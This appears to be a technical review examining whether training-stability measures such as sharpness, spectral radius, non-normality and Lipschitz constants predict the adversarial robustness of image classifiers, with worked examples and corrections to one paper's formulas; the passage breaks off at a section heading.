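# Training stability and adversarial robustness: do spectral and Lipschitz measures predict how robust a network becomes?

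## What stability and robustness mean, and how each is measured

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class from an image's pixels and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine these scores, in many small steps that lower a loss, a measure of its errors on example images. Research on training stability studies whether and why these steps settle down or instead oscillate and diverge. Research on adversarial robustness studies how well a trained network keeps classifying images correctly when an attacker can change each image by up to a set amount. This report is about whether measurements of the training process or the final weights predict that robustness.

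Spectral and Lipschitz measures are attractive mainly because they take less computation than testing robustness directly. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) timed their standard evaluation of one mid-sized network at 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. Calculating the most that a weight matrix can stretch its input requires no images. Researchers could also use a measure available during training to stop a poor run early. There is some reason to expect such measures to be linked to robustness. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, Ma (2025) trained networks with different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. The networks had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test images but very unequal robustness.

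### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the network gets wrong even though the change δ is too small to alter the true label. The size of δ is usually measured by a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a list of numbers. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels and δ is (0.03, −0.04). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.04. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length, 0.05, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.07. The ℓ0 norm is the number of altered pixels, 2.

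Most work in this field uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which means each colour value may change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The leaderboard's ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and its ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, is 4/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Because it depends heavily on the limit, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot robust accuracy against perturbation size and show that the curves of different networks can cross. When they moved the limit away from the leaderboard's ℓ2 value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks changed rank by five places or more. A measure that predicts the networks' ranking at one limit may therefore not predict it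 at another.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that *RobustBench*'s default setting of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, and reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images.

### Attacks, certificates and gradient masking

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. For a small change δ to the picture, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times δ. If every pixel may move by at most ε, this estimate is largest when each one moves by exactly ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is what the fast gradient sign method does. With a gradient of (0.5, −2) and ε = 0.1, the best change is (0.1, −0.1), and the loss rises by about 0.25. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the limit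 and takes many smaller steps of this kind, commonly 20, moving the picture back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

A single attack can miss an adversarial perturbation, so evaluators combine several. AutoAttack, the ensemble behind the leaderboard, runs four in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction, and the last, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. It is thorough but can need up to 7,566 passes through the network. Scionis and colleagues compared it with the combined result of a large pool of other attacks. On networks set aside for testing, AutoAttack came within 2% of that result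 under the ℓ∞ norm.

Robust accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed. A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within the allowed limit alters the network's answer, and the share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound. If the network still answers 60% of inputs correctly under attack and certificates cover 40%, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds because certified lower bounds are often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification.

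The worst errors in this literature come from gradient masking, where attacks fail because the network's gradients are uninformative, making it look more robust than it is. For example, a network that first rounds its input to a few coarse levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. The best-known example is defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. Its proponents claimed that it cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%. As *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts, a later attack by Carlini and Wagner succeeded every time, with or without the defence.

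Evaluators take several precautions. The leaderboard excludes networks with zero input gradients, random outputs, or an internal optimisation loop. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats an older checklist: attacks should suit the defence, differ from one another, and run until they converge. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) also applies a transfer test to its own method. Adversarial examples made on another network should do less damage than examples made directly against the defended one. If they do more, the direct attack probably had too little gradient information.

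A training method that flattens gradients could lower a sensitivity measure and also raise measured robustness. The sensitivity measure would then appear to predict robustness, but the link would disappear under a better attack.

### A current baseline and the floor effect

The standard defence is adversarial training: training on inputs that have been perturbed to raise the loss, so that the network learns to resist such changes. Formally it is a problem in two layers,

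minimise over w the average of [ the largest loss(x + δ, y; w) over all permitted δ ],

where w stands for the weights and y for the correct label. In practice PGD finds an approximate worst δ for each batch of pictures, and the optimiser then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. Every PGD step requires another pass forward and back through the network, which makes the method expensive.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 as part of a replication of earlier work. They trained one version with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), one with adversarial training, and one with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves are disturbed. They then attacked the networks with 100-step PGD, pushing each picture towards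 a chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracy in per cent; a dash marks a setting without a comparable figure.

| ℓ∞ limit | SGD | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 94.1 | – | 87.8 |
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 79.1 | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 83.2 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 78.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 61.6 |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | – | 14.2 |

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack leaves 0.7% of the ordinary network's answers unchanged, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about six points. These results come from one kind of attack, so the true values may be lower. On the leaderboard, AutoAttack reduces an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.78% on clean inputs to 0.0%.

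The SGD and SAM columns show a floor effect. The two networks differ by 12.6 points at 1/255, but at 8/255 they differ by only 0.1 points, or ten of the 10,000 test images, and their order is reversed. Correlating a property of ordinary networks with their robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore mostly mean correlating it with noise. Robust accuracy can distinguish ordinary networks only at much smaller perturbations, around 1/255 to 3/255 for ResNet50. Another remedy is to record the smallest successful perturbation for each image and compare the networks' averages, which have no such floor.

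A study could also avoid the floor by mixing ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But the two groups differ by 60 points in robustness, so any quantity that differs between them will correlate with robustness, even if it can't be used to rank the networks within either group.

### Gradient descent, curvature and stretch

Gradient descent changes the weights by w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss and η is the learning rate, or step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same update but computes the gradient on a random batch of examples. The curvature of the loss limits how large η can be. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes this curvature.

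For a loss of 5w₁² + ½w₂², the Hessian has the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1). An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. This Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and the larger is the sharpness of the loss. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w₁ by 1 − 10η and w₂ by 1 − η. With η = 0.15, the factors are −0.5 and 0.85, so both weights shrink towards the minimum. With η = 0.25, the factor for w₁ is −1.5, so gradient descent diverges. The threshold is η = 0.2, which is 2 divided by the sharpness.

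Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors, which eigenvalues can understate. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, yet it sends the vector (0, 1), of length 1, to (2, 0.5), of length about 2.06. A two-by-two matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and its singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes, here about 2.12 and 0.12. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch any unit vector. The ratio of the largest to the smallest, here about 18, is the condition number. For the diagonal Hessian above, the eigenvalues and singular values are the same and the condition number is 10. Multiplying a matrix by 100 makes its spectral norm 100 times larger but does not change its condition number, so the condition number alone does not show how sensitive a layer is in absolute terms.

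The Lipschitz constant extends maximum stretch from matrices to functions in general. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, taken over all inputs (global) or near one input (local). For f(x) = 3x, it is 3 everywhere. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, has a global constant of 1/4, which it attains at x = 0. Near x = 5, its local constant is only about 0.007. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects earlier papers that put the sigmoid's constant at 1, an error that would multiply a bound by four for every sigmoid layer.

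The Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm. If f adds up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of ℓ2 length ε moves the sum by at most about 55ε, but a change of ℓ∞ size ε can move it by 3,072ε. Spectral norms measure ℓ2 stretch, while the most common robustness test limits the ℓ∞ size of the change, and converting a bound from one norm to the other makes it looser.

### Four meanings of stability

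The word "stability" has several uses in this literature, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

The training iteration is stable when a small deviation in the weights dies out over later steps, as in the gradient-descent example. Stability depends on both the optimiser and the loss, since the same minimum can be stable at one learning rate and unstable at another.

A learning algorithm is stable with respect to its training data if replacing one example and retraining barely changes the result. A body of theory connects this kind of stability to performance on new data.

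Stability can also refer to how the size of a signal changes as it passes through layers. If each of 50 layers shrinks its input by a tenth, about half a per cent of the signal is left, and if each enlarges it by a tenth, the signal grows more than a hundredfold. Gradients can shrink or grow in the same way as they travel backwards during training. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector.

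Stability of the classifier's output means that small changes to the input produce small changes in the scores. Of the four, this is the closest to adversarial robustness, but the two differ. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten also multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten, yet changes none of its answers. Robustness depends on the sensitivity relative to the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score.

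Ma works through a linear model whose training iteration is stable but whose output is highly unstable after training. The model has d inputs, but the target depends only on the first, and the other inputs are zero in all the data. Gradient descent corrects the first weight, but the others keep their random starting values because their gradients are always zero. The loss still falls to zero on both training data and new data. An attacker can change each of the other inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the output by ε times the sum of those weights' absolute values. With 3,072 inputs, starting weights of standard deviation 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is roughly 0.77.

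The Hessian of this model depends only on the average square of the first input. Changing the size of the leftover weights therefore has no effect on sharpness or the largest stable learning rate, but the damage an attacker can do ranges from zero to arbitrarily large, depending on that size. In this model, robustness can be predicted from the size of the weights but not from sharpness. Deep networks may behave differently, since their layers multiply inputs by weights and so couple sensitivity to inputs with sensitivity to weights. But anyone arguing that stable training leads to robust outputs still has to explain what controls the network's sensitivity in directions absent from the data.

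### Three meanings of "predicts"

The strictest kind of prediction is a proved bound. Suppose a picture's margin is 2 and the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 4 around that picture. Then no change shorter than 2/4 = 0.5 can flip the answer. This holds for every network, provided the constant is valid throughout the region in question. But a bound computed by multiplying the layers' constants can be too loose to be useful for ranking networks. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants, and it can be much less. For example, a layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by one that does the reverse, has a product bound of 4 and a true constant of 1. Ten such pairs have a product bound of about a million, even though together they leave the input unchanged.

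A correlation across trained networks is logically weaker but often more useful in practice. Croce and colleagues estimated a local Lipschitz constant for networks on their leaderboard by searching, within 8/255 of each of 256 images, for the two inputs whose outputs differed most relative to the distance between the inputs. The estimates showed a clear relationship with robust accuracy. However, the search is itself a 50-step PGD procedure, so this predictor requires extra computation beyond training. The relationship also changes with depth in the network. Two of the most robust networks were among the least smooth in their middle layers, possibly because they used a different activation function, the nonlinear operation inside each layer. Normalising for the scale of the outputs largely removed this contrast.

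Two measures can also correlate because they share a cause. In *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning*, Andriushchenko (2024) examined the long-standing belief that flat minima generalise better (do better on new data) and concluded that sharpness tends to track training settings such as the learning rate rather than generalisation itself. Similarly, a high learning rate could produce both flatter minima and more robust networks, in which case sharpness would correlate with robustness without influencing it.

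Prediction by intervention tests this directly by changing the measure on purpose and checking whether robustness changes too. SAM is designed to reduce sharpness, and the gain from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255 is consistent with sharpness affecting robustness. Crawford and colleagues examined which weaknesses SAM removes. They trained sister networks from different random starts and computed the smallest perturbation that fools a network through patterns the sisters also rely on. It averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) both with and without SAM, compared with 0.051 (about 13/255) after adversarial training. SAM appears to have removed flaws peculiar to a single network without reducing its reliance on fragile but predictive patterns. The experiment also doesn't isolate sharpness as the cause of the gain, because SAM alters the whole course of training. That would require showing that sharpness fell and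 that other explanations, such as smaller weights or larger margins, do not account for the gain.

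## Measures of the training step: sharpness, spectral radius and non-normality

Take two copies of a training run that are identical except for a small shift δ in the weights of one. Training is stable if the gap between them closes over later steps. The gradient at the shifted weights differs from the gradient at the original ones by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, and gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient. After one step the gap is therefore

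δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ,

where I is the identity matrix. The update operator of gradient descent is J = I − ηH.

Because the Hessian is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and each step multiplies the gap along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. As in the earlier two-weight example, the steepest direction becomes unstable first, so training is stable only while the sharpness stays below 2/η. At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200. Above the threshold, each step carries the weights across the valley floor to a higher point on the other side. Along a flat direction (λ = 0) the factor is 1, so the gap stays the same. Along a direction of negative curvature the factor is above 1, so the gap grows.

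The calculation is exact only for a quadratic loss. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so its Hessian changes as the weights move.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness during full-batch training, in which every step uses the gradient over all training examples. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. In one VGG, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough that the sharpness stayed below 2/η, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

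With ordinary step sizes η, the sharpness soon reaches 2/η. In a small fully connected network trained at η = 0.01, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction once the sharpness passed 200, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then kept falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, whereas training on a quadratic would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again, which showed that the larger step size had been limiting it.

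This makes sharpness hard to use as a predictor of robustness. Two networks that reach the edge of stability at the same learning rate η both have a sharpness of about 2/η, even if they differ in other ways. If they trained at different learning rates, the difference in their sharpness mostly reflects those rates. Andriushchenko's finding that sharpness tracks training settings is what we would expect.

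When a network is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, its sharpness typically falls at the end of training because the second derivative of this loss becomes small once the margins are large. Sharpness measured late in training therefore partly reflects how large the scores have grown, even though scaling up the scores doesn't change the network's answers.

Why sharpness rises is unsettled. Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, attribute the rise to alignment between successive layers' directions of greatest stretch. This alignment would also make the output more sensitive to changes near the input.

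### Mini-batch training

Nearly all practical training uses small random batches, and there the sharpness of the full loss levels off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different quantity that does settle at the threshold. For a batch B with loss gradient g and Hessian H_B, they define

batch sharpness = average of (gᵀH_B g) / average of ‖g‖²,

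with both averages taken over random batches. It is the curvature that each batch's loss has along that batch's own gradient, with more weight on batches whose gradients are long. Suppose there are two equally likely batches, one with a gradient of length 1 and curvature 10 along it, the other with length 3 and curvature 50. The batch sharpness is (1 × 10 + 9 × 50)/(1 + 9) = 46.

Sharpness is lower on the full batch than on single batches partly because different batches are steep in different directions. If one batch's Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 0, and another's has the same eigenvalues with their directions swapped, each has a sharpness of 100, but the average of the two Hessians has a sharpness of 50.

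Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there regardless of batch size in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a small ResNet, all trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. When Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate in the middle of training, the loss spiked even though the full-batch sharpness was below 2/η for both the old and the new learning rate, so full-batch sharpness can't have been what limited stability. Smaller batches consistently led to lower full-batch sharpness, but its level also depended on the run's history and didn't fit a simple power law.

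They also distinguish two kinds of oscillation that look alike in a loss curve. With a fixed step size, the randomness of the batches alone keeps the weights moving, even where the loss is quite flat. Increasing the step size makes this motion larger, but it settles again, whereas oscillation caused by excessive curvature moves the weights into another region. An oscillating loss is therefore weak evidence of high curvature. The experiments cover only image classification and leave out momentum and Adam.

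According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, Wang and Roberts (2026) found that such instabilities steer gradient descent towards flatter regions, because the directions of greatest curvature rotate while training is unstable. They link flatness to better performance on new data, which is different from adversarial robustness.

### Momentum and Adam

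Most practical optimisers carry information from one step to the next. SGD with momentum keeps a velocity v, a decaying sum of past gradients, and updates v ← βv + ∇L(w) and then w ← w − ηv. The constant β, often 0.9, controls how slowly past gradients decay. A small deviation now has components in both the weights and the velocity, so the update operator has twice as many rows and columns as it does without momentum. Its block rows are (I − ηH, −ηβI) and (H, βI).

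Along a single eigenvector of the Hessian, this reduces to a two-by-two matrix with rows (1 − ηλ, −ηβ) and (λ, β). Its eigenvalues z solve

z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0.

As λ increases, training becomes unstable when one solution passes −1. Setting z = −1 in the equation gives λ = 2(1 + β)/η, so momentum of 0.9 raises the threshold from 2/η to 3.8/η. Cohen and colleagues give the same formula, and in their experiments with momentum the sharpness rose to this value and levelled off.

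The equation also shows a weakness of the spectral radius as a warning sign, which is that it does not change with sharpness over most of the stable range. In that part of the range, the two solutions are complex numbers with equal absolute values. Since their product is β, each has absolute value √β, or 0.949 for β = 0.9.

Adam combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight, dividing each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been. If M is the diagonal matrix of these divisors and is held fixed, the operator without momentum is J = I − ηM⁻¹H. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, compared real Adam with "frozen Adam", which keeps momentum but holds M constant. Frozen Adam becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹H, the preconditioned sharpness, exceeds 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η),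 which is 38/η for β = 0.9. The factor 1 − β in the denominator appears because Adam averages past gradients, while ordinary momentum adds them up. In full-batch training with real Adam, the preconditioned sharpness settled at this threshold.

The raw sharpness did not settle. Adam can enter a steep region and increase its divisors to compensate, so its stability does not strictly limit the curvature of the solution. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests this as one reason Adam is so forgiving to use. Because of this compensation, networks trained equally stably with SGD and Adam can also have very different sharpness.

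### Non-normality and transient growth

A spectral radius below 1 guarantees that deviations eventually die out, but if the operator is non-normal, they may grow first. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5. Applying it repeatedly to the vector (0, 1) gives vectors of length 2.06, 2.02, 1.51, 1.00 and 0.63. The deviation roughly doubles in the first step and doesn't fall below its starting size until the fifth.

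Plain gradient descent has a symmetric operator, so it cannot behave like this. Momentum makes the operator non-normal in almost every case. For frozen Adam without momentum, the operator is non-normal when HM and MH differ. Their difference has entries H_ij(m_j − m_i), where m_i is the divisor for weight i, so it is non-zero whenever the Hessian couples two weights with different divisors, which is practically certain in any real network.

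Several quantities measure how far an operator departs from normality. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors of J, and let κ(V) be its condition number. When the eigenvectors are perpendicular and of unit length, κ(V) is 1, and as two of them become parallel it goes to infinity. Writing J as VΛV⁻¹, with the eigenvalues in the diagonal matrix Λ, gives

‖Jᵗ‖ ≤ κ(V) ρᵗ,

where ρ is the spectral radius and ‖Jᵗ‖ the most that t steps can stretch any deviation. This is an upper limit and can be far from the truth. The matrix above has only one eigenvector direction, a situation known as an exceptional point, so κ(V) is infinite. Yet it never stretches anything by more than a factor of 2.12.

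The ε-pseudospectrum of J is the set of all numbers that can become eigenvalues after a change to J of size less than ε. For a normal matrix, it consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues. For a non-normal matrix, it can be much larger. Changing the zero in the example to 0.125 moves an eigenvalue from 0.5 to 1. Half the identity matrix has the same eigenvalues, but moving one of them to 1 takes a change of size 0.5.

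The Kreiss constant K(J) turns this into a bound on growth. It is the largest ratio, over all ε, between the distance the ε-pseudospectrum extends beyond the unit circle and ε itself. The Kreiss matrix theorem then states that

K(J) ≤ largest ‖Jᵗ‖ over all t ≤ e·n·K(J),

where n is the dimension and e ≈ 2.718. The lower half is the more informative one, since it guarantees growth. For a normal matrix with spectral radius below 1 the constant is 1, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes, and there is no growth at all.

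Ariq and Wiest (2026), in *Transient Amplification in Cascaded Gradient Methods*, prove that eigenvalues alone don't generally determine how much a deviation can grow before it decays. They study a pair of coupled iterations in which one variable drives another. In the simplest case, each variable is multiplied by γ < 1 at every step, and the first feeds into the second with strength c. Both eigenvalues equal γ for any c, but the largest growth is of order c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a deviation grows about 37-fold before it decays if c = 1, and never grows if c = 0. If new noise enters at every step, the variance of the second variable scales as 1/(1 − γ)³. Ariq and Wiest credit Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) with earlier measurements of transient growth caused by momentum.

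### Ghosh's test of κ(V) as a warning of loss spikes

Ghosh (2026) applied these ideas to network training in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*. The test network had ten inputs, twenty hidden units and one output, with 241 weights and biases in total. It was trained on 500 examples of a synthetic regression task, a setup small enough to calculate the full Hessian every fifth step. A step counted as a loss spike if its loss was more than 15% above the minimum over the previous ten steps.

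With momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.18, the run had nine spikes between steps 15 and 95 and then converged smoothly. κ(V) was mostly between 50 and 500 during the spikes and mostly between 10 and 30 afterwards. The spectral radius stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout. A second run with momentum of 0.95 had 14 spikes, and κ(V) again fell by roughly a factor of ten when they stopped, but the spectral radius briefly reached 1.28.

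Ghosh repeated the experiment with five random seeds but did not reproduce the separation. Each run began with 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. This warm start suppressed the sharp spikes, and κ(V) stayed between 30 and 100. Ghosh describes these values as consistent with the stable baseline, but they lie mostly above the original run's stable range of 10 to 30 and overlap its unstable range. An alarm set at 50 would have gone off during runs with no sharp instability.

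Sharpness provided an earlier warning than κ(V). It crossed the paper's threshold at about step 10, which was 23 to 85 steps before the spikes. κ(V) provided no warning of the first two spikes and 10 to 45 steps' warning of later ones. The comparison somewhat favors sharpness, because its single crossing at step 10 counts as a warning for every later spike.

The threshold is also wrong. Ghosh writes it as 2/((1 + β)η) and gives its value as 11.1, but that formula yields 5.8. The value 11.1 is 2/η, the threshold without momentum. The correct threshold with momentum, 2(1 + β)/η, is 21.1. Ghosh puts the learning rate at about 1.7 times the stability limit, which by the 2/((1 + β)η) formula implies a sharpness of about 9.9. At that sharpness, the learning rate is less than half the correct limit.

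The steady spectral radius is also not very surprising. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the operator's 482 eigenvalues, and every flat direction of the loss contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1. This network has many flat directions near a minimum, because doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged. Slightly negative curvature raises the spectral radius above 1, and a Hessian eigenvalue of −0.03 is enough to produce 1.04. The growth bound above can reveal hidden growth when the spectral radius is below 1, but it was never below 1 in the measured run.

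### A one-weight example, checked

Ghosh shows the mechanism in isolation using a single weight with loss ½λw², where λ = 5, η = 0.18 and β = 0.9. The operator has rows (0.1, −0.162) and (5, 0.9). Its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 0.806i, which give a spectral radius of 0.949, while its spectral norm is 5.1. These figures are correct. The stretch ‖Jᵗ‖ last exceeds 1 at step 32, which is consistent with the paper's "approximately" 30.

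The paper also puts κ(V) at about 34. With eigenvectors of unit length, it is about 6.2. (As it happens, 34 is the last step at which the bound 6.2 × 0.949ᵗ still exceeds 1.)

Even the κ(V) of 6.2 depends on the choice of units. The velocity can equally be recorded as ηv, the actual displacement per step, instead of v. This leaves every weight in the run unchanged but gives an operator with rows (0.1, −0.9) and (0.9, 0.9). The eigenvalues are the same, but κ(V) drops to about 1.6 and the largest stretch falls from 5.1 to 1.43. Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike quantities. A weight displaced by 1 has a gradient of 5, so the recorded velocity becomes 5. If the weight starts at a displacement of 1 with no velocity, it never again gets further than 0.89 from the minimum.

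Closer to the stability threshold, transient growth occurs whichever units are used. The table shows the same calculation for other sharpness values, with η and β unchanged. The last row gives the greatest distance from the minimum that a weight reaches when it starts at distance 1 with no velocity.

| | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 15 | λ = 20 | λ = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
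| κ(V), velocity recorded as v | 6.2 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 47.8 | 165 |
| κ(V), velocity recorded as ηv | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 36.5 |
| Greatest later distance | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 8.6 |

At a sharpness of 21, just inside the threshold, the weight swings out to 8.6 times its starting distance before it converges, and the loss rises more than seventyfold. The spectral radius does not capture this growth. Ghosh's central idea therefore still holds after the corrections. Such growth could explain loss spikes in a network, though the paper presents this as a conjecture.

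For SGD with momentum, the operator of a whole network splits into one such two-by-two block for each eigenvalue of the Hessian, and κ(V) is the largest value among the blocks. Once η and β are fixed, κ(V) therefore depends only on the Hessian's eigenvalues. It becomes infinite when ηλ equals (1 + √β)² or (1 − √β)², which for these settings means an eigenvalue of 21.10 or 0.0146. A sharpness within about one unit of the threshold would produce the values of 50 to 500 seen during the spikes. A small eigenvalue passing close to 0.0146 would produce them too, and might explain the isolated late peaks. κ(V) adds no information to the full list of Hessian eigenvalues, although it weights them in a way that reflects transient growth.

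Ghosh's main theorem needs two corrections. First, growth is possible only if κ(V)ρᵗ exceeds 1 for some step t, not "if and only if" as the theorem states, because κ(V)ρᵗ is only an upper limit and exceeding 1 doesn't guarantee growth. Second, log κ(V)/log(1/ρ), rounded up, marks the end of the period in which the bound permits growth, not the earliest step as the theorem states, because κ(V)ρᵗ is largest at the start and then shrinks. For the one-weight example, the formula gives 35, the first step at which the bound rules out growth.

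### No clean signal for Adam

Under Adam, κ(V) showed isolated peaks, including one of 141 near step 400, but no pattern tied to the loss spikes. The calculated spectral radius rose to about 33, even though the loss had converged by step 50. Ghosh attributes both results to the frozen-divisor approximation, which fails when M changes quickly.

Another possible explanation for the spectral radius of 33 is that the operator in these measurements, I − ηM⁻¹H, leaves out momentum. If Adam trains at the edge that Cohen and colleagues found, the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹H is about 38/η, so this operator has an eigenvalue of about 1 − 38 = −37. A spectral radius in the thirties is therefore roughly what we would expect from healthy training with momentum when the analysis omits it.

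This operator has no exceptional points, where two eigenvectors merge, although Ghosh interprets the peak at step 400 as a near miss with one. Multiplying the operator by M^(1/2) on the left and M^(−1/2) on the right gives I − ηM^(−1/2)HM^(−1/2), which is symmetric. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, and the original has a full set of eigenvectors because the symmetric one does. Measuring each weight in units of 1/√m_i makes the operator normal, with κ(V) = 1, so its non-normality in the original units comes entirely from the spread of the divisors. Including momentum brings exceptional points back through the same two-by-two blocks as before.

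### Commutators between layers

The difference HM − MH is a commutator, which for two symmetric matrices is zero exactly when they share a set of eigenvectors. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, uses commutators to describe the trained network instead of the optimiser. The most directly measurable commutator compares two matrices at each layer. The first is WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix, and it shows which directions the layer stretches most. The second averages the products of the output's gradients with respect to the layer's input, and it shows which directions the output is most sensitive to. Two other commutators compare the weights with quantities inside the network, one with the slopes of the activation functions and the other with the sensitivity passed back from later layers.

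Nyström shows that training need not align these matrices, so the commutators may not shrink. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the commutators can settle at non-zero values, and they need an additional damping mechanism to decay. In the experiments, the network's relative error fell by about three orders of magnitude, but the commutator involving the activation slopes did not decay. A small commutator can also be misleading, because large contributions from different sources sometimes cancel. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) argues that the randomness of mini-batch training could supply this damping, though for a related but different set of operators.

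The commutators measure whether the matrices' directions agree, not how large the sensitivity is, though they may look closer to robustness than κ(V) does because one of these matrices records sensitivity. If both matrices are multiples of the identity, their commutator is zero however strongly the output reacts to a change.

### Loss spikes are not adversarial examples

Ghosh's study measures loss spikes. It includes no attack on the trained network and no robust accuracy, and its task is regression, so an attack could not cause misclassification. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) is also about unstable training rather than robustness. Kim and colleagues use a single forward pass, before training starts, to estimate whether a transformer's training will diverge. Their main score, the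 share of eigenvalues close to 1 in absolute value, ranked a run that diverged above one that did not 99.5% of the time. Their operators describe how a signal changes from one layer to the next, so they concern the network's function more directly than an optimiser's update operator does. They also track κ(V), and they deal with the problem of units by rescaling the signals to a common spread and the eigenvectors to unit length.

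Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, deliberately disturbed training runs. A single spike in the learning rate permanently ruined one reinforcement-learning algorithm, while two others that had scored comparably before the spike recovered. If stability can differ this much between systems that perform similarly well, we have little reason to assume that it tracks robustness without measuring both.

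Ma's linear model shows that training stability and robustness can be completely unrelated. The model's leftover weights affect neither the gradients nor the Hessian, so their size doesn't change the update operator of gradient descent, momentum or Adam. In this model, the spectral radius, κ(V) and the Kreiss constant therefore predict robustness no better than sharpness does.

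## How a stable minimum limits sensitivity to the input

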